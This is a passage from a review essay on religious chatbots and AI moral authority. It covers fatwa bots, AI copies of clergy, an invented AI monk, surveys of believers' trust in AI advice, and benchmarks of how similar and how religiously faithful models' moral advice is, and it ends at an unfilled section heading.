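In Islam, a scholar's standing matters when someone wants a fatwa, a ruling on a question of Islamic law. Ahmad sorted about eighteen Islamic chatbots and related tools by who runs them, what subjects they cover, how they find their answers and which branch of Islam they follow. He also compared their "authority posture", his term for a range that runs from educational disclaimers to answers that resemble a fatwa.

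| System | What it answers from | How it presents its answers |
|---|---|---|
| UAE Fatwa Council chatbot | A fixed set of authoritative texts | Automated replies to common fatwa questions |
| Ask AiDeen, in the Muslim Pro app | Cites the Quran and sayings of the Prophet, but does not disclose its model | Guidance in the style of a fatwa |
| ChatILM, from IslamiCity | Cites the Quran and sayings of the Prophet | Explanations that it does not present as fatwas |
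| SheikhGPT | Discloses very little | A virtual scholar who gives rulings and explanations |

The system with the most official backing is also one of the most restricted. Dubai's religious authorities similarly limited Virtual Ifta to a fixed set of common questions. A council that issues rulings in its own name has a lot to lose if its chatbot invents a verse, more than the developer of an unofficial app does. For that developer, a scholarly persona may be the quickest way to make users take the app's answers seriously.

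A chatbot can exercise some authority even while denying that it has any. Shaykh AI, which draws on the teachings of the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi, told Religion News Service that it was neither human nor "a spiritual authority myself." Ahmad lists a service of the same name among those that aim to give fatwa-like answers on a wide range of topics. A man who asks such a service whether he may take out a mortgage, and is told that he may not, has received something very close to a ruling, even if the opening screen carried a disclaimer.

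Ahmad recommends disclaimers that separate education from fatwas, and boards of jurists who can correct a system's errors. He also worries that chatbots that adapt to a user's inferred beliefs could keep showing people opinions they already favour. The answers would suit users better, but users would have less reason to trust the chatbot as an independent guide. A chatbot built for one community, such as the Shia system WisQu, may earn more trust from its members but deepen divisions with others. Ahmad compared the systems' features and did not study their users, so his survey identifies designs worth testing but does not establish which ones people defer to.

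### Copies of living teachers

Some clergy have made AI versions of themselves. Justin Lester, pastor of Friendship Missionary Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, made one that church members can consult when he is unavailable. According to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*, he told a television station that he had given it his books, his social media accounts and every sermon he had ever preached. He said it evolves every day.

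A double like this avoids some of the problems of other machines. The sermons come from the real Lester, who has lived among his congregation, and a member who gets a strange answer can ask him about it on Sunday. But he has not approved each answer, so the double may repeat an opinion from an early sermon that he has since abandoned, or apply his views to a marriage he knows nothing about. A member who then says "my pastor told me to leave" would be wrong about who had advised her. No figures are available on how many members use the double or what they ask it, so it is unclear whether this happens.

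Users can check an AI copy of a teacher more easily if it cites its sources. Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York. The system could cite the video and timestamp for statements it attributed to him. Sarvapriyananda was impressed, but he still didn't think it could be a guru, because a guru is expected to have lived the teachings. His objection is close to the theory of credibility-enhancing displays, since a copy can direct people to evidence of how the original person lived but can't add to it.

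### Krishna avatars and an invented monk

Other religious chatbots have no clergy behind them. *God(bots) and Authority* (Davis, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) examines how makers present the religious chatbots that the researchers found in app stores and on the web. In preliminary findings, the researchers identify three overlapping presentations: an assistant used as a tool, an avatar that speaks as a particular religious figure, and an "angel" with access to higher knowledge. They suggest that the presentation may affect how much spiritual authority users perceive, but they have not yet tested this on users.

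GitaGPT gives users free advice from AI avatars of Krishna, who teaches the warrior Arjuna in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, builds websites for a living. Sahu says he trusts the app because it is based on the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked in ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026).

Sahu's question doesn't distinguish the scripture from the software. Even if every line of the Gita is true, a language model still has to select which line applies to a quarrel over an inheritance and work out what follows from it. In other settings, a guru or priest does this interpretation, and people know who did it. The persona hides this step by presenting the text and its interpretation as the words of the same speaker. In the same article, Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University, makes the related objection that a sacred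 text needs a community to interpret it.

Yang Mun, an elderly monk with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers, does not exist. His website states that he is real, and in one video he describes being born in a Chinese village in 1939 and moving to Kansas as a child. Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) traced him to Shalev Hani, a marketer in Israel. Only some of the videos carry labels disclosing the use of AI. Three experts who reviewed the videos said the wellness advice in them was generic and had no basis in Buddhist scripture.

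Yang Mun has not lived a holy life, but many followers evidently accepted his robe, temple and life story as signs of a real teacher. Generating a video of a sacrifice takes almost no money or effort, and none of the hardship of a real one. If people come to know this, footage of real monks may also become less convincing.

Maria Wickersham, a therapist in Seattle, had learned about mindfulness from a meditation course before she found Yang Mun. She commented on one video that he had taken the words out of her brain, which suggests that she recognised ideas she already held and may not have been deferring to him. But she also said that the deception felt like a betrayal and would make her question whether she could trust anything. The advice had not changed when she learned who made it, so her reaction shows that it had mattered to her who she thought was giving it, even though she agreed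 with it.

### What follower counts and downloads measure

An audience of 2.5 million doesn't necessarily show moral authority, because people can follow an account with one tap, without committing to anything. Another AI-generated character, Rabbi Goldman, had over 1.5 million followers when Instagram took the account down, according to Religion News Service. The rabbi's videos repeated an old stereotype about Jews and money, and viewers could have followed him out of agreement, amusement or disgust.

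Payment is a somewhat better sign of commitment. Hani says he has made more than $300,000 since launching Yang Mun in October 2025. The monk's 30-day "healing journey" costs $49.99. If all the money came from that programme, about 6,000 people bought it, or roughly one for every 400 followers. This estimate is only an illustration, because Hani also sells cheaper products and advice on making AI characters, but it suggests that only a tiny fraction of followers may have acted on their trust.

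Download counts have a different weakness, because someone who installs a religious app for its prayer times and never asks it a question counts the same as someone who asks it about right and wrong every day. Messages from grateful users, such as the hundreds that Sahu says he receives, leave out people who found the advice useless or followed it and regretted it.

To learn about deference, an operator would have to ask users what they planned to do, show them the answer, and ask some weeks later what they had done. Operators of religious chatbots could do this cheaply with users' consent. They would still need to compare how often these users changed their decisions with how often people did after asking a pastor or thinking about the question overnight.

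### Whether machines strengthen the clergy

Cheong argues that people who expect machines to replace clergy overlook how much the machines depend on clergy. Clergy decide whether a machine is acceptable and explain this to believers. They select its texts, help to train it and arrange for hard questions to be referred back to them. They can also influence the technology more widely by writing ethical guidelines for the companies that make it. Cheong calls this "bounded religious automation", meaning that existing religious authorities set the limits for the machine.

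Several of Cheong's examples support this account of who is in control. At the Grand Mosque in Mecca, robots answer questions about rituals in eleven languages, but also show visitors the clerics' schedules and can connect them to a scholar by video. Cathy, a chatbot for the Episcopal Church in the United States, runs on ChatGPT but gives priority to a library that includes the Book of Common Prayer and more than 1,000 pages from the church's website. A priest co-developed Cathy, and when users ask for advice, it often suggests speaking with a priest or counsellor.

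It is less clear whether the arrangement makes clergy more credible. A referral to a scholar strengthens the scholar only if people follow it, which an operator could check by counting the video calls. Sponsorship can also reduce a religious body's credibility, as happened to the temple in Singapore, even when the body controls the machine. Cheong's evidence comes mainly from cases in which clergy chose to adopt a machine and were still managing it, so it probably leaves out projects that embarrassed their sponsors.

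Apps without clergy limit the argument further. No religious body had to approve GitaGPT before people began asking it for advice, and Yang Mun built a larger audience than most living monks ever will. Machines can evidently attract believers without a priest's permission. Defenders of Cheong could reply that these machines still depend on the standing of real clergy. The Buddhist teacher Venerable Juewei made this point when she objected to Yang Mun's appearance, saying that "people trust a Buddhist monk." But Yang Mun's dependence on clergy differs from Xian'er's. The temple in Beijing benefits when Xian'er sends a question to its master, whereas Yang Mun sends his followers to a shop.

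Machines could therefore strengthen the clergy who run them while weakening clergy in general. Competition may already be pushing religious teachers to run their own. ABC News reports that the popularity of AI has encouraged successful gurus, including Deepak Chopra and Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, to launch chatbots. Their followers can now consult an approved version, but they can also compare its answers with those of a general chatbot that isn't designed to follow the guru's rules.

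Clergy can also lose authority through what they say. After a young woman from a family in Chennai, India, died in a car crash, a well-known guru told her mother that karma had caused the death. Her aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, found this cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT, which she said did not judge them, while they looked for a better guru. They have since found a kinder one but still use AI because his time is limited.

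A stronger test of Cheong's argument would follow congregations over time. A church with many parishes could introduce a chatbot in a random half of them and, a year later, compare how often people in the two groups consulted their priests. The study should also ask parishioners which source they followed when the priest and the chatbot disagreed, because people may consult their priest as often as before but give more weight to the chatbot's advice.

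## What believers, clergy and the public say in surveys and interviews

Until someone runs a trial like that, surveys and interviews are the best evidence of where chatbots fit among believers' other advisers. Their main weakness is that they rely on self-reports, and participants in the AdviceAI experiments were poor judges of how much a chatbot had influenced them.

### How often religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice

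Zheng and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September, and registered their main predictions in advance. They recruited both groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced them by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. More than half of each group were Christian and roughly a quarter were atheist or agnostic. Only four people in each group were Muslim, so the results mostly describe Christians and nonbelievers.

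Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used the same scale to report how often they prayed and attended services, and the researchers averaged those two answers to score religious behaviour. People with higher scores tended to seek chatbot advice more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Religious behaviour therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often participants sought the advice.

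Demographic differences explained little of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, people in both studies scored 0.30 points higher on asking chatbots for each extra point of religious behaviour. By that estimate, someone who prays and worships every day would score almost two points higher than someone who never does either.

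But a correlation doesn't show how common the habit is. Devout people could ask chatbots more often than atheists do and still ask only a few times a year. People who take paid online surveys are probably more at ease with chatbots than most Americans, and the believers among them may not be typical of a congregation.

### Why religious people might ask more

The researchers used mediation analysis, as Jackson and colleagues had done in Singapore, to look for the reason religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more. If they do so because they ask everyone more, participants who are more religious should also seek more moral advice from other sources. Among equally religious participants, those who seek more advice elsewhere should also ask chatbots more.

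The analysis measures both steps and multiplies them. In the first study, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with 0.26 more points of seeking moral advice in general, and each extra point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.88 more points of asking chatbots. The product is 0.23, out of a total association of 0.32. The measure of general advice-seeking covered 13 sources, none of them chatbots or religious sources, so the result was not true by definition.

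| Part of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Through a general habit of seeking moral advice | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Through seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Through the other traits in the model | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Not explained by any of these | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The general habit therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the link in the first study and 45 percent in the second. Perceived moral authority is the second-largest factor in the first study, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the link in both.

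The evidence that religion raises the perceived authority of chatbots is also weaker than it appears in the table. In the second study, more religious participants were more likely to call chatbots trusted moral authorities, but adjusting for demographics reduced the estimate from 0.16 to 0.07, with a plausible range of −0.03 to 0.18, and it was no longer statistically significant. The mediation model used the unadjusted figure. In the first study, the link remained almost unchanged after the same adjustment. The difference between the studies may be due to chance, or to the researchers removing the word "accurate" from the question after the first study. In both studies, people who saw chatbots as moral authorities asked them more often, whether or not they were religious.

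The second study offers little support for the simpler explanation that religious people obey machines because they are used to obeying. More religious participants scored much higher on a scale of respect for authority, and this appeared to explain about a third of the link when the researchers considered it alone. But it explained none of the link in the joint model, which also included the general habit of seeking advice. Similarly, a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike appeared to explain part of the link when considered alone, but none of it in the joint model.

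Zheng and colleagues had also suggested that people who believe in objective moral truth might care less about who or what tells them that truth. Religious participants did believe in it more, but participants who believed in it asked chatbots no more often than those who didn't.

The questionnaire could have somewhat inflated all of these estimates. Participants reported their religious behaviour, general advice-seeking and chatbot use on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Answers from people who tend to choose high numbers would make every step of the main path look stronger. When participants rated how religious they were, on a differently labelled scale, the correlations with asking chatbots were lower, at 0.21 and 0.27. The researchers suggest that the behavioural measure may be more nuanced and less affected by people's wish to look good, which could also explain the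 gap.

The paper concludes that religious people may be receptive to AI "because of" their religiosity, though it acknowledges that its data, from a survey taken at one moment, cannot establish causation. People who worry a lot about doing right might both pray more and ask more advisers. The Duke experiments, in which thinking about God made people more receptive to AI recommendations, are better evidence that religion has some effect of its own, but they did not involve moral advice.

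### Trusting AI as much as a pastor

In November 2025, the Barna Group, a company that polls American Christians, asked 1,514 adults online whether spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor." Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30 percent agreed, which its summary rounds up to "one in three." According to Christianity Daily, that total includes people who agreed "strongly" and those who agreed "somewhat." Among practising Christians, 34 percent agreed and 60 percent disagreed.

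Agreement was slightly lower among non-practising Christians (29 percent) and non-Christians (27 percent), according to Beliefnet. These gaps are in the same direction as those in Zheng and colleagues' surveys, but they are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Younger people agreed more often. Barna reports 44 percent agreement among Millennials, although Beliefnet and Christianity Daily both give 40 percent for the same survey.

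The statement compares two advisers, so people can agree with it without much trust in either. Someone who thinks pastors are frauds could agree that a chatbot is just as trustworthy. This is a plausible reason for many of the non-Christians who agreed, since most of them presumably have no pastor. It is less likely to explain the agreement of practising Christians, so their 34 percent is more striking.

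Barna conducted the research with Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed faith technology company, according to Barna's press release. A company in that business benefits if churches think their members already consult AI. In Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots*, Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, argues that pastors have an opportunity to teach their congregations to use the technology well, a conclusion that suits Gloo's business. Nothing indicates that the partnership affected the figures, but it gives readers good reason to check the wording of the questions before accepting the headline.

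The rest of the poll shows a good deal of unease. Forty-eight percent of practising Christians said they would trust AI completely or somewhat with their spiritual growth, and 61 percent said the same about achieving financial stability. But 83 percent worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72 percent that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. Copeland calls this combination "genuinely confounding", though it is less confounding if people want help from AI but want their pastor to stay in charge.

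Barna also surveyed 442 Protestant pastors, and only 12 percent said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. They were less worried than practising Christians about AI replacing pastors (63 percent), even though their own jobs would be at stake. They worried more about scripture (94 percent), where they are well placed to notice mistakes. Even so, a separate Barna report found that around 60 percent of church leaders use AI for personal purposes at least a few times a month, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

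In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and 73 percent said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. By contrast, 46 percent would give it at least a small role in mental health support. The 73 percent leaves at most 27 percent who would accept AI as an adviser on faith, close to the 30 percent in Barna's poll who consider it as trustworthy as a pastor. The two polls asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but they give no reason to think that most Americans accept AI as a spiritual authority.

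Churchgoers are more divided about pastors using AI to help prepare sermons. In a Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025, 44 percent approved of it and 43 percent opposed it, Christianity Daily reports. In the same survey, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

None of these polls asked whether people defer too much. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) came closer, with a general survey of Americans that was not about religion. Among chatbot users, 39 percent said they were becoming overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22 percent said they had felt manipulated. These responses cover every kind of question, from recipes to divorce. They are also self-reports, so they would miss any influence that users don't notice.

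### What people say makes guidance legitimate

Three interview studies from 2026 asked more open questions:

- Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, had 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden build chatbots with a tool that requires no programming. In sessions of about an hour, each chaplain was to make one chatbot for students in general and three for fictional students, one of whom was grieving.
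- Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, had eight young Korean Christians keep prayer diaries for two weeks. They then showed 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries, storyboards of four imaginary AI prayer tools. Nobody tried a working version.
- Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus for about 40 minutes each.

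These samples are small, and the researchers recruited many participants through personal networks or online groups. The interviews therefore can't show how common a view is, but they do show the reasons people give for it.

Some believers want a guide who knows them personally. A 35-year-old man in Das and colleagues' study had tried a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita and found its answers confident but generic. He pointed out that in the scripture, Krishna has known Arjuna through many lives. An American church member quoted by Word In Black (2026) also wanted a guide who "hears from God and knows you as a person."

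A Swedish chaplain counted ChatGPT's memory of past conversations against it, because nothing guarantees that the chatbot will keep a secret. People who confide in clergy expect to be known, which such a memory might seem to help with, but they also expect their confidences to be protected.

Participants also wanted guidance from people who had lived what they taught. One chaplain said that if he read a student a chatbot's advice on finding meaning, the advice would be correct but the student would be disappointed. Hearing from someone who has struggled with the question is different, he said, because it is "a meeting between two lives." A Hindu participant objected to apps in which Krishna answers on demand, saying that an encounter with a deity should come after years of discipline and austerity. These remarks are close to Sparrow's argument about moral authority and to the theory of credibility-enhancing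 displays. They are some of the best evidence that believers consider sacrifice when they judge a machine, which the preacher experiments did not test directly.

A Finnish chaplain raised another concern, that a chatbot can give any kind of information without taking responsibility for it or caring about the person. Douglas Yeung, a social scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a related point in Insights. He says religious people have always trusted in things beyond human understanding, but have done so through clergy, texts and communities that had built up wisdom and accountability over centuries.

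If a congregation's guide must be accountable for it, even a chatbot that never made a mistake would have no standing to fill that role. But a church could adopt a chatbot, review its answers and take responsibility for bad ones, as a council that issues fatwas through its own chatbot presumably must. This would partly meet the demand for accountability, but it would not help believers who want a guide who has suffered.

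Some Christians disagree about whether God works through AI, a question that more accurate chatbots would not settle. Meisha Dawson, a minister in training, told Word In Black that the Holy Spirit guides people to the truth and does not use AI as a vehicle. Erricka Bridgeford, who runs a mediation centre in Baltimore, argued in the same article that God has long worked through tools that people made.

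### Advisers who don't tell people what to do

Many of the chaplains did not describe their work as giving moral verdicts. One said that in pastoral care people discover the solution within themselves and need the chaplain's help to carry the burden. Others stressed silence and listening. By this standard, the chatbots they built acted more like authorities than a chaplain would. When one chaplain typed that he had recently lost his mother, he got about 300 words back, and another complained of getting five bullet points in reply to a general question.

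The chaplains had about five minutes for each chatbot and little experience with the technology, and more careful instructions could have made the replies shorter. They also have a professional interest in being irreplaceable, and they meet only the students who come to them. A Norwegian chaplain noticed that some students had already talked to Snapchat's AI and still wanted counselling. Students who were satisfied with the AI would not have booked an appointment, so she would not have heard from them.

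The Korean Christians also wanted to keep control of their prayers. One had asked ChatGPT for help and disliked the result because it wrote everything for him. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. But only 9 of the 21 participants said they would use the imaginary tool that discussed their prayers with them, fewer than for any of the other imaginary tools. One participant thought it would feel like being interviewed by a very analytical person, and another feared that prayer would turn into a conversation with someone other than God.

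By comparison, 13 would use a tool that occasionally printed one of their own old prayers, apparently at random. In their diaries, participants had described finding answers to prayer in chance remarks and passages from books. They could take a surprising printout the same way, as an answer that came through the machine but had God's authority. BlessU-2's visitors may have responded to its randomly chosen verses for the same reason.

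### Asking a machine because it cannot judge

The interviews also suggest that AI appeals to some people because they can speak freely without feeling judged, which has little to do with moral authority. A 31-year-old Hindu man said that caste rules barred him from touching certain scriptures because he was not a Brahmin, so he used AI as "a loophole" to learn what they contained. He wasn't sure the answers were accurate, but he could ask freely without worrying about ritual or feeling judged. A Korean participant said she would tell an AI things that are difficult to tell other people. One of the diary-keepers complained that his church judged prayers by their length and wording.

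These people turned to a machine, or imagined doing so, partly because it had no standing to disapprove of them. If that motive is common, frequent use of chatbots for moral questions could mean that users see them as having less authority than clergy. That would also help explain why perceived authority accounts for so little of the link between religion and asking chatbots.

People respond differently when the AI has a sacred persona. Another Hindu participant used to laugh with his friends at invented quotations from the Gita on Instagram. When he saw a realistic AI video of Krishna speaking similar lines, he was uncomfortable laughing because it felt like laughing at the deity. He felt this even though he knew the scripture well enough to recognise the lines as false. Someone who had never read it would have less protection. Das and colleagues' participants valued AI as a way to access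 scripture, but several objected to software that speaks as a god.

### Why the surveys and the temple experiments seem to disagree

Temple visitors' doubts about robot preachers are compatible with the survey results, because Jackson and colleagues compared machines with human preachers, while Zheng and colleagues compared more religious people with less religious ones. A religious woman could consult a chatbot more often than her atheist neighbour and still trust her pastor far more than the chatbot. Barna's poll shows both patterns, since practising Christians were slightly more likely than others to rate AI as highly as a pastor, but most of them did not.

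It is still unclear why believers would consult AI when they rate it so far below their clergy. There is little evidence so far that they dislike machines that recite, such as Mindar, but welcome chatbots because they can respond to a person's troubles. The Korean participants were least interested in the tool that conversed, and the Hindu man who tried the Gita chatbot found its answers impersonal. American Christians in the online sermon experiment also gave an AI author lower ratings when no robot was involved, so a stiff mechanical performance can't fully explain the low ratings.

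People's acceptance of AI seems to depend on whether the activity is directed at God. They may accept a machine's help in deciding whether to lend money to a brother but reject it in worship, wherever each takes place. Pew's respondents were much more willing to let AI support people's mental health than advise them on their faith. That result could also reflect a difference between public rites and private advice, but prayer is often private too, and the Korean participants were uneasy about AI there.

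The best-supported explanation is that believers accept a machine as an extra source of advice but not as a substitute for clergy. The robot in the temples took the preacher's place, whereas people in Zheng and colleagues' surveys who asked chatbots tended to ask many other sources as well. The second survey also found a stronger link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots among people with better access to other advisers. One would expect the opposite if believers used chatbots because they had nobody else to ask. However, that pattern did not appear when the researchers used participants' own ratings of their religiosity, or their interest in asking chatbots, so it may be due to chance. An extra source can also become a substitute over time, especially if it is available when clergy are not.

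The studies also measured different things. Jackson and colleagues recorded ratings, donations and offers to hand out flyers, while Zheng and colleagues relied on people's memory of how often they asked. Neither team measured whether anyone followed moral advice. In the AdviceAI experiments, participants thought poorly of an adviser with an absurd record, but its advice still influenced them. Believers might likewise rate machines low on credibility and still be influenced by them. If so, the ratings would be a poor guide to deference.

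When and where the surveys took place could also explain some of the difference. Jackson and colleagues surveyed temple visitors in Japan and Singapore during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and Zheng and colleagues surveyed mostly Christian and nonreligious Americans in 2025. Nobody has asked the same people both sets of questions.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could recruit several hundred churchgoers and a comparison group of nonreligious people, all facing a real moral decision, such as whether to report a relative's benefit fraud. Everyone would get advice from the same chatbot, but the researchers would randomly vary how they received it. Participants would either talk with the chatbot or read a single fixed answer, and would do so either alone at home or in a small discussion group. The advice would either supplement an appointment with their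 pastor (or a counsellor, for the nonreligious) or replace that appointment for two weeks.

Participants would rate the chatbot's credibility and record their intentions both before and after receiving the advice. A month later, the researchers would ask participants what they had done. With consent, the researchers could also count the moral questions in participants' chat histories, which would show whether religious people ask more of these questions or only report asking more.

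Each explanation predicts a different result. If believers object to being given a substitute, their ratings should drop when the chatbot takes the pastor's place, even if it converses well. If recitation is the problem, the fixed answer should do badly in every setting. If the public setting matters most, the discussion groups should give the lowest ratings. If believers rate the chatbot poorly throughout but change their decisions as much as nonreligious participants do, what people say about a machine's authority is a poor guide to its influence on them.

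## Tests of whether AI advice makes moral views more alike

Chatbots could make believers' moral views more alike even if believers use them only as an extra source of advice, because so many people consult the same few systems. For this to happen, different models have to give similar answers, people have to move towards those answers, and moral views have to become less varied across communities as a result. Researchers have often measured how similar the models' answers are, with partly conflicting results. They know less about whether people move towards those answers, and almost nothing about whether views become less varied across communities.

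### How similar models' answers are

The best-known measurements come from creative tasks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and used software to score how similar each pair was in meaning. Answers to the same request from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river.

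Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither team gave the requests to people, who might also say that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, which shows that a model can give answers other than its usual one.

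In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three leading models and five human annotators judged 500 short cases, such as whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable. Any two models gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time, only slightly more often than any two people (88 percent). The gap was much larger for their reasons. When they judged everyday acts to be wrong, the overlap between the principles two models cited, such as harm or promise-keeping, averaged 0.69 (1 would mean identical lists), compared with 0.42 for two people. Five people can't represent the variety of a whole society, so the true gap may be larger.

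Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar narrowness when they gave ten older models 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models' ten most common values made up 82 percent of the values they mentioned, while the human commenters' ten most common made up 35 percent. Autonomy accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and less than 6 percent of the commenters'. When commenters were evenly split, the models often settled on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Although the study compares each model with a crowd, a user deciding whether to ask a chatbot or post on the forum faces the same comparison.

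Models disagree on hard cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. Most of the other 21 were cases philosophers also dispute, such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb or editing the genes of human embryos. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in 2025 that models agreed little on everyday dilemmas. How similar models look therefore depends a lot on the questions, and a test made up of easy cases will overstate their similarity.

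Models can also share priorities while giving different verdicts. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had three models choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. A model with these priorities might recommend taking a job abroad over staying near an ailing parent. The measure ranks each model's choices, so it doesn't show whether human advisers would favour the same values.

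In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 Americans and 23 models the same ten conflicts between values. In one, a user with little in savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work. An adviser who puts autonomy first writes the letter, while one who puts helpfulness first goes through the user's finances before writing anything. Thirty-seven percent of the people ranked either autonomy or helpfulness highest across the ten conflicts, but none of the models did. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones.

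Mitic and colleagues found that the models cover only about 2 percent of the range of human priorities. That figure is a volume in four dimensions. Along any single dimension, the models cover about 39 percent of the human spread, and 0.39 to the fourth power is about 0.02. The models' range is clearly narrower than people's, but 39 percent gives a better sense of how much. The study also measured only the models' default behavior, and users can ask for something different.

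### Everyday questions and missing religion

Models may also resemble each other in what they leave out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AllFaith benchmark to test whether models mention religion when it might be relevant. The researchers searched about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations for personal and ethical questions that did not mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness, and added some questions from faith communities. Then 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The benchmark consists of the 150 questions on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most.

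Each of 27 models answered every question once, and another model checked the answers for any mention of religion. The standard was very low, since an answer passed if it suggested meditation or listed a rabbi among people to talk to. On average, about one answer in twelve passed. Most models were close to this average, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results by topic. People expected religion in answers about grief 59 percent of the time, and models mentioned it 16 percent of the time. For personal ethics, the figures were 45 and 5 percent.

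These gaps are larger than a typical set of moral questions would produce, because the researchers chose the questions with the greatest mismatch. People's average rating was also close to "maybe", so they saw religion as a possible part of an answer rather than a necessary one. They were imagining a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know each other's faith, while a chatbot usually answers a stranger.

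Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a philosophical matter and neglect it as a source of practical help. The evidence for this is shaky, because the paper lists grief both among the topics on which models mentioned religion most and among those on which they mentioned it least. The similarity between different models' answers is better established, and it matters more for homogenization. A widow who consults three chatbots may well find that all of them suggest therapy and none mentions prayer.

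Leaving religion out can change the advice. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 555 dilemmas drawn from seven religious traditions and secular philosophy. Two AI judges scored each conversation from −1 (advice that goes against the user's tradition) to 1 (advice that a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). When the models did not know the user's faith, they averaged 0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam.

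In one case, a Muslim employee had a weekly client meeting that clashed with Friday prayers, and he planned to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that Friday prayer is an obligation to pray with others, but then called missing it "a strategic choice." After reading many such failures, the researchers concluded that all five models share a "secular therapeutic default", treating religious rulings as options and guilt as a feeling to relieve.

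If the researchers are right, models share a moral outlook as well as a style. But the researchers based this description on their own reading of failed conversations, which they did not code blind. One of the two AI judges was also one of the models tested. The scores measure how well answers fit a tradition, not how similar the answers are to each other, since two answers can both be unfaithful to Catholicism in different ways.

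### Advice about changing religion

About 35 percent of American adults no longer have the religious affiliation they grew up with, so a shared bias in advice about conversion could affect the balance between faiths. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, looked for such a bias in 20 models. They told each model that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. The 14 religious categories, which included atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 combinations and 3,640 answers. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings of a sample of 28 answers agreed closely with those of six people.

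None of the 20 models treated religions alike, which would mean being equally encouraging about joining and leaving each one. On average, they favoured joining over leaving for Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Israelsen and colleagues do not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and how much they demand of members.

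However, the models disagreed about most religions. For nine of the 14, no more than three quarters of the models leaned the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it, so the average looked neutral even though hardly any of the models were. The Claude models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the others tended to encourage it. Different chatbots may therefore push people in different directions, which would not make people's views more alike.

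Disagreement among chatbots protects variety in moral views only if people use different chatbots. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 77 percent market share for GPT, so one company's model may matter more than the disagreements among the rest.

### Whether people move towards the models

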